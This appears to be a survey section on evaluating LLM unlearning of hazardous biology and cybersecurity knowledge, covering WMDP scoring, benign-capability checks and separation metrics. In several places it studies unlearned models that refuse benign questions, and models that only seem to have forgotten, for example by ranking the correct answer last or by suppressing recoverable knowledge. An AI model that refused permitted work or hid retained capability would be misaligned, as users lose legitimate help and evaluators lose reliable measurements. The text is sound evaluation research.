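Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions track more dangerous knowledge by testing both models on 122 biosecurity questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, though only for one unlearning method. Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

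### What accuracy near 25% can mean

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that has lost the knowledge will score about 25%, but so will a model that can no longer write. The test counts the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, even if the model would never produce any of them. If a broken model always gives D the highest probability, its accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer is D, which is about a quarter when the correct answers are evenly spread.

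The probabilities of the letters give more information than the choice alone. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) measures how evenly a model spreads them, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{c}\bar P(c)\ln\bar P(c)$$

where $\bar P(c)$ is the probability of option $c$, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. With four equally likely options, $H$ is 1.39. With 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, it is 0.17. A model with 25% accuracy and low entropy is choosing confidently and usually wrongly, perhaps because unlearning taught it false answers. High entropy fits lost knowledge, but it also fits a broken model, so the evaluator still has to read some written answers.

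In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) let two unlearned versions of Zephyr generate their own next token and counted it as valid only if it was exactly A, B, C or D. One version used RMU, and the other used ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice. Both scored about 30% on biosecurity. But only 40% of the RMU model's answers were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. The ELM model gave valid answers 90% of the time and got about 30% right.

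The overall scores matched because Jang and colleagues gave every invalid answer 25% credit, the score expected from guessing. If they had counted invalid answers as wrong, the RMU model would have scored about 16% and the ELM model about 27%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of valid answers and the accuracy among them, as well as the overall score.

### Scores far below 25%

Suppose a model recognises the right option in 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 400 + 150 = 550 right, or 55%. A developer then trains it to rank the right option last whenever it recognises it. Only the 150 lucky guesses are still correct, so the score falls to 15%. The model has not forgotten the answers despite the low score, since anyone who picks the option it ranks last will get 55% again.

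A model without the hazardous knowledge can also score 15%. If it writes something other than a letter for 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 600, it gets about 150 right. This can happen only when the evaluator scores written answers and counts invalid ones as wrong. If the evaluator instead takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable, every answer is valid, and 15% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance. The model's choices must then still depend on which option is correct.

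Avoidance can also produce a score of exactly 25%. If the model in the first example still picked the right option in 100 of the 400 questions it recognised, it would get 100 + 150 = 250 right. To detect this, the evaluator can count how often the correct option comes first, second, third and last in the model's ranking. If the model is only guessing, the correct option should be in each position about 25% of the time.

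Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, study models that process both images and text. They use the term "reversible anti-knowledge" for cases where a model ranks the right answer last, and they require that the ranking reveal nothing about the answer however the evaluator orders the options. Their method lowers the probability of the true answer and trains the model to admit ignorance. It reduced one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about forgotten people from 49.17% to 1.67%. Guessing would give an accuracy that low only if each question had 60 options, so the model either avoided the right answer, which would fail the paper's own requirement, or mostly declined to choose.

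### Why 25% is not always the right floor

Some WMDP questions can be answered from clues in the options alone. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Gemma 2B answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. It still answered 39 of these correctly in every order when the prompt left out the question. A model could lose all its biology knowledge and still use such clues to score well above the 25% expected from guessing. Running the test without the questions, before and after unlearning, shows how much of the score comes from these clues.

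Other questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the whole cybersecurity test. If a perfectly unlearned version kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed the rest, it would score

$$\frac{0.25\cdot108+0.58\cdot20}{128}\approx0.30$$

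If it answered all the harmless questions correctly, it would score 37%.

The forget set may also lack the knowledge that the test covers. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched WMDP's forget documents for longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that the document taught something related to the answer in only one. They therefore estimate that the documents cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five matches are too few to support a precise figure.

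If the estimate is roughly right, a method that removes only what the documents teach can lower cybersecurity accuracy by only a few points. Hu and colleagues report a drop of 3 to 5 points for their own method. A fall to 25% may mean that the model has lost a more general ability, such as working out what a program does.

### Twelve methods tested on choosing and writing

Fan and colleagues tested whether multiple-choice results agree with what a model writes. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and general encyclopaedia text as the retain set. Unlearning took 125 steps of four examples each. For the methods that train the model to refuse, GPT-4o first rewrote the biosecurity texts as questions and answers.

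They scored each model twice on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The first score was ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. For the second, the model wrote its answer, and a separate language model trained on logical inference judged whether that answer implied the correct one. The entailment score is the share of answers that did:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\text{ entails }y_i]$$

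Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 when $\hat y_i$ entails $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. For the Verrill question, "B. Quenby" would score 1 and "A. Marlow" would score 0. A lower score suggests more forgetting.

These answers were not fully open, because the prompt still listed the four options and began with two examples of the required format, such as "C. tiger". A model that always wrote out a random option would score about 25%, while one that produced only gibberish would score about 0%. Below 25%, a lower entailment score can therefore reflect worse writing rather than less knowledge.

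Fan and colleagues also measured general ability with both multiple-choice and open questions. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA. The open tests were IFEval, in which the model had to follow written instructions, and GSM8K, in which it had to solve school mathematics problems. The table summarises the results, which the paper mostly presents as charts.

| Family | Methods | Forgetting when choosing | Forgetting when writing | General ability |
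|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the forget text | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Generally strongest | Generally strongest, but NPO's answers are broken | NPO much worse at writing than RMU; SimNPO best overall |
| Disrupt internal activations | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | RMU about level with NPO | RMU clearly different from NPO | RMU best overall; TAR much worse at writing |
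| Train refusals | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | Weakest | Varies widely; DPO strongest | DPO close to the original at writing; IDK+AP poor |

SAM, IRM, LAT and TAR are meant to make forgetting harder to reverse. RR is a variant of RMU, and IDK+AP combines refusals on the forget set with normal answers on the retain set.

NPO and RMU reached almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%, in different ways. After NPO, the four answer letters had nearly equal logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Meaningless tokens had much higher logits, so the model would not have written any of the letters. The multiple-choice test could not detect this because it compares only the letters with each other. After RMU, the letters' logits were spread about as widely as in the original model but in a different order, so the model chose other options.

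The difference between NPO and RMU appeared when the models had to write their answers. On one question, both chose the same wrong letter, but NPO then repeated a meaningless string, while RMU wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither answer is usable, though RMU's consists of ordinary words. Broken text rarely implies a correct answer, so NPO's low entailment score partly reflects damage to the model.

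Fan and colleagues report MMLU accuracies of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU, so the two methods can be equal on multiple-choice tests of general ability only on average. An evaluator using MMLU alone would have noticed some of NPO's damage without any written answers.

Models trained to refuse can decline a question and still prefer the correct letter, so they appear to have forgotten little on the multiple-choice test. Their entailment score can be much lower because a written refusal does not imply the correct answer. The high multiple-choice score is strong evidence against a claim that the knowledge was removed.

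IDK+AP lost much more general ability than DPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to IDK+AP's loss function, which raises the probability of refusals more aggressively. Training with DPO for a few passes before switching to IDK+AP preserved more of that ability.

The way an evaluator reads a choice can also change the ranking of methods. Instead of comparing letters, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the options' full texts:

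$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question without the lettered options and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in option $a$. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared several such formats on Zephyr. For 100 questions from each WMDP subject, they searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if it was short enough.

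NPO and RMU both lowered the success rate slightly when the correct letter only had to score higher than the other three, and considerably when it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write the answer itself, RMU lowered the rate on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format.

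### Low accuracy from general damage

A model can also reach 25% on WMDP by losing most of its other knowledge. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, UUE, with several others. UUE adds small modules to the model and limits the modules' changes to directions that barely affect the model's activations on retained text. UUE-L is a version with fewer trainable parameters. ME+GD makes predictions on the forget set as even as possible while training on the retain set. The table gives their results for Zephyr. The last two columns, calculated from these results, show how much of the original accuracy above 25% remained.

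| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Biosecurity kept | MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 26.5% | 27.1% | 0% | 6% |
| ME+GD | 26.4% | 27.3% | 32.2% | 4% | 20% |
| NPO | 48.2% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 59% | 53% |
| RMU | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% | 40% | 49% |
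| UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% | 30% | 66% |
| UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% | 27% | 68% |

Gradient ascent achieved almost perfect forgetting on WMDP, but it also left the model guessing on the ordinary subjects in MMLU. NPO kept a larger share of the biosecurity knowledge than of the general knowledge, so its forgetting was not selective at all. UUE and UUE-L were the most selective, but they still lost about a third of the MMLU accuracy above chance and kept more than a quarter of the biosecurity accuracy.

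Wang and colleagues say their MMLU evaluation focuses on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so some of the loss may be damage to neighbouring subjects. The figures are also weak evidence of how well the competing methods can perform. RMU scored 40.9% on biosecurity here, but 27% in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, which used different models and settings and where RMU's MMLU accuracy was 60%.

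Unlearning can leave a model's general knowledge nearly intact. Shkabrii and colleagues lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%.

### What open answers cost in reliability

Multiple-choice scoring gives the same result each time for the same model and prompt, and it doesn't require judging what an answer means. An entailment score depends on a second model, whose false positives can inflate the score when few answers are correct, just as false positives inflate a low harmful rate.

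Fan and colleagues kept the options in the prompt to make the inference model's judgements more reliable. Removing them would test recall more directly, but correct answers would vary more in wording, and some answers would be partly right or add a false detail to a true statement. The judgements also depend on the reference answer. The paper compares outputs with the original model's response in one place and with the true answer in another, and these differ whenever the original model was wrong.

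As with a safety judge, the evaluator needs human labels for answers from both models. These should come from subject experts who do not know which model wrote each answer. Most of the sample should be answers that the inference model marked as correct, because few remain after unlearning and each one affects the score. The experts should also label some rejected answers, since the inference model may reject a correct explanation in unexpected words, and the knowledge would then be counted as forgotten.

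## Checking that benign prompts are still answered well

Unlearning usually does the most damage to benign answers on topics close to the forgotten content. The checks below therefore start with distant subjects, such as arithmetic, and end with prompts that contain forgotten content.

### General benchmarks

*ICCU* (2026) checks for collateral damage using a pooled score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The pooled score shows broad losses of knowledge. For example, in the original WMDP experiments, an older method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), cut Zephyr's MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 40.7%. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reprints these results.

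Unlike MMLU, GSM8K tests writing, because one garbled step in a school mathematics problem can make the final answer wrong. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, DPO did better than methods such as NPO on GSM8K and IFEval, but not on MMLU.

MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation. The model answers 80 two-part questions, and an LLM judge rates the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr's rating fell from 7.33 to 5.48 after SSD, but only to 7.10 after RMU. MT-Bench has too few questions on each topic to show whether the model has become worse at one subject.

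### The retain set

TOFU's retain set is much closer to its forget set than a general benchmark is, since both sets consist of questions about invented authors. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) tested ten unlearning methods on TOFU. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, three methods reduced the combined score on retained authors to zero, even though all three included a term meant to keep the model close to the original on the retain set.

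A good score on the retain set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the developer trains on that set during unlearning. The model may still answer questions about those authors but fail on others that it previously handled equally well. To check this, the evaluator can leave some authors out of the retain set during unlearning and test the model on them afterwards.

For WMDP, developers often use general encyclopaedia text as the retain set. This text is so different from virology text that the retain loss may do little to preserve benign virology knowledge, and a test on similar encyclopaedia text won't reveal the damage.

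### Closely related subjects

The original WMDP results for RMU show how much an average can hide.

| Test | Zephyr before unlearning | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Virology fell almost to chance, while the average lost one point. If every question counts equally, a change of $\Delta_s$ in a subject with $n_s$ of the $N$ questions changes the average by

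$$\Delta=\frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

Virology has 166 questions, so its loss of 26.5 points lowers the average by only 0.3 points. Sampling error on the average is about 0.8 points either way, so an evaluator who looked only at the average could mistake the loss of a whole subject for noise.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since virology overlaps with the content the model is meant to forget. Without a retain-only model, nobody knows how much virology a perfectly unlearned model would keep.

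Lee, Han and Yun (2026) provide a newer comparison on Qwen2.5-14B in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They removed the answer options from the WMDP biology and MMLU virology questions, let the model write its own answers, and had an LLM judge mark each one as correct, incorrect or refused. Their own method, token inoculation, trains the model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse when the marker is absent, as it is in normal use. The model keeps the knowledge, so the method can support only a claim of suppression.

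| Model | Biosecurity, correct | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Token inoculation | 5.3% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

RMU kept 72% of the original model's correct virology answers, and NPO kept 16%. Refusal training kept 63%, but this figure understates the harm to users, because the model declined almost half of the questions. An evaluator who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that NPO did no damage to benign answers.

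Token inoculation leads RMU by eight questions in a single run. Lee and colleagues also chose each method's settings partly by its accuracy on the same multiple-choice virology questions, so all the methods may do worse on new questions.

One neighbouring subject cannot show how far the damage extends. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and searched Wikipedia for up to 1,000 related articles per topic. Then they had a language model write five multiple-choice questions for each article, which produced about 353,000 questions in total. For a forgotten topic $c$, they define the ripple effect at distance $x$ as the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

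$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\mid d(c,c')=x\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the unlearned model, and $U$ is the accuracy on a related topic $c'$. The distance $d$ comes from embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers.

All eight methods tested on Llama-3 8B lost the most accuracy on topics close to the forgotten ones. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from them, but with gradient difference and TAR it stayed low even on distant topics. ELM produced nearly the same accuracy curve on four models, which suggests the pattern of damage depends more on the method than on the model.

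After unlearning, accuracy fell far more on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings rather than concepts. However, developers do not normally train on the WMDP questions, so the new questions may be easier to answer from common knowledge.

Articles with similar embeddings can also be about unrelated subjects. The seven articles closest to "Agent Orange", the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include an album of that name and the blood orange. An evaluator should read a sample of the neighbours before relying on the curve.

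Unlearning a fact can damage facts with similar wording as well as facts about the same subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. After removing Verrill, the evaluator should therefore ask the model where other novelists come from as well as what they wrote.

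A language model can write such neighbouring questions quickly. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives a model a passage from the forget set and asks it for five safe questions about terms in the passage. The model is told to prefer terms on the border between general biology and expert virology. One example is the question of what cytomegalovirus is, which a medical student might want to know.

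### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts that seem harmful but are safe to answer, including about 1,000 that are especially likely to trigger refusals. Both detect models that refuse safe requests because they contain alarming words. The unsafe prompts are needed too, because a model that answers everything would pass a test made only of safe prompts.

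Many XSTest prompts depend on a double meaning, so a model can pass the test and still refuse real questions about a sensitive subject. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic case in *BLUR*, a benchmark for overlap between forgotten and retained content. In that case, a user asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon.

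The evaluator should check whether the answers are correct as well as whether the model refuses, since checking only for refusals would miss a model that replies with gibberish.

### Forgotten content inside benign prompts

Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forget and retain questions separately. A model can do well on such a test by classifying each question as forget or retain, but real prompts are not so clearly separated. They therefore made small changes to two existing benchmarks.

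One test on TOFU put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. In a printed example, a model trained only on the retained data invented an answer about the forgotten author and answered the other question correctly. The DPO model answered well when asked about retained authors alone, but it usually refused both questions when they were combined. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget prompts and corrupts them before the model processes them, did the same. ECO could also fail to forget, as in the printed example, where it answered both questions correctly. Gradient ascent scored about the same with one question or two, but its score on retained authors was already lower with one question.

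One study replaced a wrong option in each of the MMLU questions used alongside WMDP with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. The original Zephyr generally did better on the changed questions because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30 points on college biology and by 28 points across MMLU, almost to chance. RMU+LAT, a version of RMU with adversarial training, scored below chance in every category.

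Hu and colleagues repeated this test with terms drawn at random from a list instead of one fixed term. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy rose slightly with gradient ascent, from 57.8% to 58.5%, and fell slightly with NPO, from 57.5% to 56.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and NPO make forgotten terms less likely, which helps the model rule them out as answers. RMU disturbs the model's activations on those terms, which can also disturb activations on the rest of the question. RMU's accuracy dropped less than in the earlier test, perhaps because few terms on the list are as common in the forget set as "SARS-CoV-2".

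BLUR also extends the two-question prompts to WMDP, RWKU and a set of Harry Potter questions. To score the answer to the retained question, Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. Adding a forget question reduced this overlap on WMDP from 0.23 to 0.06 for gradient ascent and from 0.19 to 0.06 for NPO. On RWKU, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for gradient ascent and from 0.19 to 0.05 for NPO.

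These drops probably overstate the effect of the forget question. The comparison has no overlap score for the original model on the combined prompts, and that model's answers also change when it has to answer two questions. It states a version of Euler's theorem for prime numbers when asked only about the theorem, but starts on a different version, about the prime factors of a number, when also asked about a virus experiment. The WMDP models were also already badly damaged. On the retain question alone, the text from gradient ascent had a perplexity of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original.

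### Measuring separation within one prompt

Jeung and colleagues turned the two-question test into a score. They put a retain question and a forget question into one prompt, in both orders, and compared each part of the answer with the correct one. Their separability score is

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

where RIS is the average score on the retain question over the two orders, and FIS is the average on the forget question. Each is the mean of a word-overlap score, a similarity score and an LLM judge's rating. A model that answers both questions scores about 0, and so does one that refuses both. The evaluator should therefore report RIS and FIS as well as the difference.

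The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had to forget 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. Higher is better in every column. The first two columns come from questions asked one at a time.

| Method | Retained authors | Forgetting | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain loss | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| ME+GD | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
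| DPO with retain loss | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| IDK+AP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| MP-ME | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| MP-IDK | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

ME+GD, which evens out the model's predictions on the forget set, looks nearly ideal when forget and retain questions are asked separately, but it barely distinguishes between them when both are in the same prompt. With methods of this kind, adding one forget question to a prompt makes the model answer the retain question as poorly as a forgotten one.

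Models trained to refuse often reject the second of two retain questions, even though the prompt contains nothing to forget. They are also more likely to answer a forget question when another forget question follows it. Training on single questions seems to have taught them to give one answer or one refusal per prompt. An evaluator needs prompts with two retain questions as a control, or refusals of retain questions will look like a reaction to forgotten content.

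Jeung and colleagues found little separation on other datasets either. On MUSE News, no method scored above 0.01. On WMDP, RMU completely failed to separate the harmful biology questions from the benign ones, although the benign ones were at middle-school level.

The last two methods in the table, MP-ME and MP-IDK, train on mixed prompts. MP-IDK learns to answer the retain question and say "I don't know" to the forget question, and it roughly doubled the best previous score. The improvement carried over to prompts with up to eight questions in a different layout, so the model had learned more than the two-question template. But MP-IDK did less well when it had to forget more authors. Its SEPS fell to 0.26 with 10% of the authors to forget. With 5%, SEPS was 0.46, but when questions about retained authors were asked one at a time, the word overlap of its answers was only 0.08, so single-question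 tests are still needed alongside mixed-prompt ones.

### The format shortcut

ECO's first WMDP classifier relied on the form of a prompt instead of its content, the kind of shortcut that Yao and colleagues warned of. The evaluation software started every prompt with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and a topic name. The word "college" often appeared in MMLU topic names but never in WMDP ones. The classifier separated the two sets perfectly, but when Thaker and colleagues removed the added phrase, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

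TOFU allows a different shortcut because nearly every question-and-answer pair contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searched for the names of forgotten authors and refused whenever it found one. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions in each standard task and made no mistakes on the retain set. It would miss a question about "the novelist from Quenby" if the answer did not name Verrill.

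They also trained a simple classifier on the WMDP forget texts. Its accuracy on the test questions was no better than chance, probably because scientific articles look very different from multiple-choice questions. A classifier trained on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions did much better on the other half. Using it cut biosecurity accuracy to 31.7% and left virology at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% after RMU. However, this classifier may have learned to tell the two question collections apart without learning to recognise dangerous content.

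An evaluator can look for a shortcut before unlearning begins. If a small classifier can separate the forget and retain prompts using only their length, punctuation and opening words, a shortcut is available. To find out whether the unlearned model uses it, the evaluator has to vary form and content separately. Suppose the forget set consists of blunt one-line questions and the retain set of long, polite ones. The evaluator writes harmful and benign requests in both styles and finds that the model answers the following shares:

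| Request | Blunt style | Polite style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3% | 45% |
| Benign | 20% | 95% |

Changing the style from blunt to polite raises the answer rate by 58.5 points, averaged over harmful and benign requests. Changing the content from harmful to benign raises it by only 33.5 points, averaged over the two styles. The usual test would compare blunt harmful requests with polite benign ones, and its results would look excellent because the model answers 3% of the first group and 95% of the second.

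*RA$^2$* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, which keeps the benign question and its answer fixed and changes only a short cue next to the question. The evaluator compares the model's accuracy with a harmless cue to its accuracy with one related to the forgotten subject. In one of the paper's illustrative prompts, the cue is a solved question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks, placed before an algebra problem. If the model is less accurate on the algebra than it is with a harmless cue, it is reacting to the cue.

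### A minimal benign test set

For an evaluation based on harmful requests such as those in PKU-SafeRLHF, a reasonable minimum is:

| Group | Prompts | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU by subject, GSM8K, IFEval | Broad loss of knowledge or writing ability |
| Ordinary requests | 200 that resemble the retain set but played no part in unlearning | The model kept only the examples it trained on |
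| Neighbouring subjects | About 10 for each of the 19 harm categories, such as how to recognise fraud | Damage close to the forgotten content |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful | The 250 safe prompts in XSTest | Reaction to alarming words |
| Two questions in one prompt | 100 with one harmful and one benign question, half in each order, and 100 with two benign questions | Failure to treat each question separately |
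| Benign requests in the style of the forget set | 100 | Reaction to form |

The original model, the unlearned model and a model fine-tuned only on the retained data should all answer the same prompts. The evaluator marks each answer as correct and useful, wrong, refused or broken. Results are kept separate for each group of prompts, because a large MMLU sample would otherwise hide a failure on subjects close to the forgotten material.

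Because the models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the original model answered well, $c$ the number that only the unlearned model answered well, and $n$ the total. The standard error of the loss is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n=200$, $b=30$ and $c=10$, the loss is 10 points (95% interval about 4 to 16). A group of 200 prompts is therefore enough to detect serious damage, but ruling out a loss of more than two or three points requires well over a thousand.

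## Comparing harmful and benign uses of the same concept

Network security is a dual-use concept, meaning that people can apply it for harmful or benign purposes. Stealing data from a network requires much of the same knowledge as protecting it. An unlearned model should stop helping people steal the data but still help them protect it. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign texts on 68 such concepts. Unlike the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, these texts also serve as the forget and retain sets.

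### Building the pairs

Kale and Harris started from a public collection of harmful prompts with unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-5 tagged each prompt with a general capability, such as cybersecurity, and skipped activities that were inherently malicious or too narrow. Annotators then merged narrow labels into broader concepts, for example SQL injection and database exploitation. Filtering reduced the 6,732 tagged prompts to 2,583, and the GPT-3.5 answers to these became the forget set.

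For each harmful answer, GPT-5 wrote a benign question on the same concept and an answer with a similar structure. These benign answers are the retain set. In one pair, the harmful query is a request for a script to steal sensitive user data, and the benign one is about how to protect such data on a network. Harmful answers average 198 words and benign ones 212, so a model cannot easily distinguish them by length.

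Two graduate students checked about 15% of the concept tags and 15% of the benign texts. Their agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.81 on the tags and 0.88 on the texts. Finally, GPT-5 wrote a test query for each of the 5,166 answers, worded to make a similar response from a model likely.

The number of pairs per concept varies greatly. The average is 38, but cybersecurity has 302, social engineering 219 and disinformation 103. Together, these three concepts make up almost a quarter of the data.

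### The six scores

Three scores measure forgetting, and three matching ones measure benign performance.

| Score | Input to the model | Measure | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmMem | First 64 tokens of a harmful answer | ROUGE-L with the rest of the answer | Lower |
| HarmQA | Harmful query | ROUGE-L with the harmful answer | Lower |
| HarmScore | Harmful query | Harmfulness from 0 to 1, rated by an LLM judge | Lower |
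| HelpRet | First 64 tokens of a benign answer | ROUGE-L with the rest of the answer | Higher |
| HelpQA | Benign query | ROUGE-L with the benign answer | Higher |
| HelpScore | Benign query | Helpfulness from 0 to 1, rated by an LLM judge | Higher |

As on TOFU, the right target for the overlap scores is the model's score before any training on the harmful answers, not zero. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 0.21 on HarmQA before that training, so RMU's score of 0.22 on the same model is about as low as the evaluator should expect. Gradient ascent scored lower, at 0.12, but this may only mean that its text no longer resembled ordinary writing on the subject.

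HarmScore measures the average severity of harm across answers, not the share of answers that are harmful. A score of 0.20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful. Kale and Harris chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because GPT-5 had written the benign data. The two models are closely related, though, and may favor similar answers.

To check the judge, two annotators rated 200 answers. Agreement with the judge was only 0.44 at first. Kale and Harris removed the examples from the judge's instructions and repeated the check on the same answers, and agreement rose to 0.72. A fresh sample might give a lower figure, because they revised the instructions after seeing the first results.

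### Contextual separation

Contextual separation is helpfulness on benign uses of a concept minus harmfulness on harmful uses of the same concept. The overall score weights each concept $c$ by its share $w_c$ of the queries:

$$\text{CtxtSep}=\sum_{c} w_c\,(\text{HelpScore}_c-\text{HarmScore}_c)$$

Every concept has equal numbers of harmful and benign queries, so the sum is the overall HelpScore minus the overall HarmScore. For Llama-3.1-8B before any training, this gives 0.26 − 0.08 = 0.18.

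Kale and Harris fine-tuned this model on the harmful and benign answers and then applied four unlearning methods. They also trained two reference models directly from the original model. They trained the retain-only model on the benign answers alone and the refusal-trained model on the benign answers plus a brief refusal for every harmful prompt.

| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmScore | HelpScore | Separation |
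|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU did best of the four methods, but its separation is only half that of the retain-only model. Some separations in the paper's first version do not match the scores beside them and are worth recomputing. For RMU, that version lists 0.38, although 0.52 − 0.21 is 0.31.

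Gradient ascent on Qwen-2.5-3B shows why a low HarmScore alone is misleading. Its HarmScore of 0.07 was the lowest of the four methods and below the original model's 0.11, but its HelpScore on benign uses also fell, from 0.33 to 0.08. The separation, HelpScore minus HarmScore, was therefore only 0.01.

As with the SEPS score, the evaluator should report HelpScore and HarmScore as well as the difference between them. A model with a HelpScore of 0.90 and a HarmScore of 0.47 would match refusal training's separation of 0.43, but its HarmScore would be about nine times as high. For safety, the evaluator should first set a maximum HarmScore and then compare separation only among the models that meet it.

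### Harm that the experiment itself put in

The original Llama model gave few harmful answers, with a HarmScore of 0.08. Kale and Harris trained it to behave harmfully, which raised the score to 0.65, and then tried to remove that behaviour. RMU reversed 77% of the increase, bringing the score down to 0.21, and SimNPO reversed 67%, bringing it down to 0.27. Both scores were still higher than the original model's. On Qwen-2.5-3B, RMU ended at 0.22 and SimNPO at 0.23, also above the original's 0.11.

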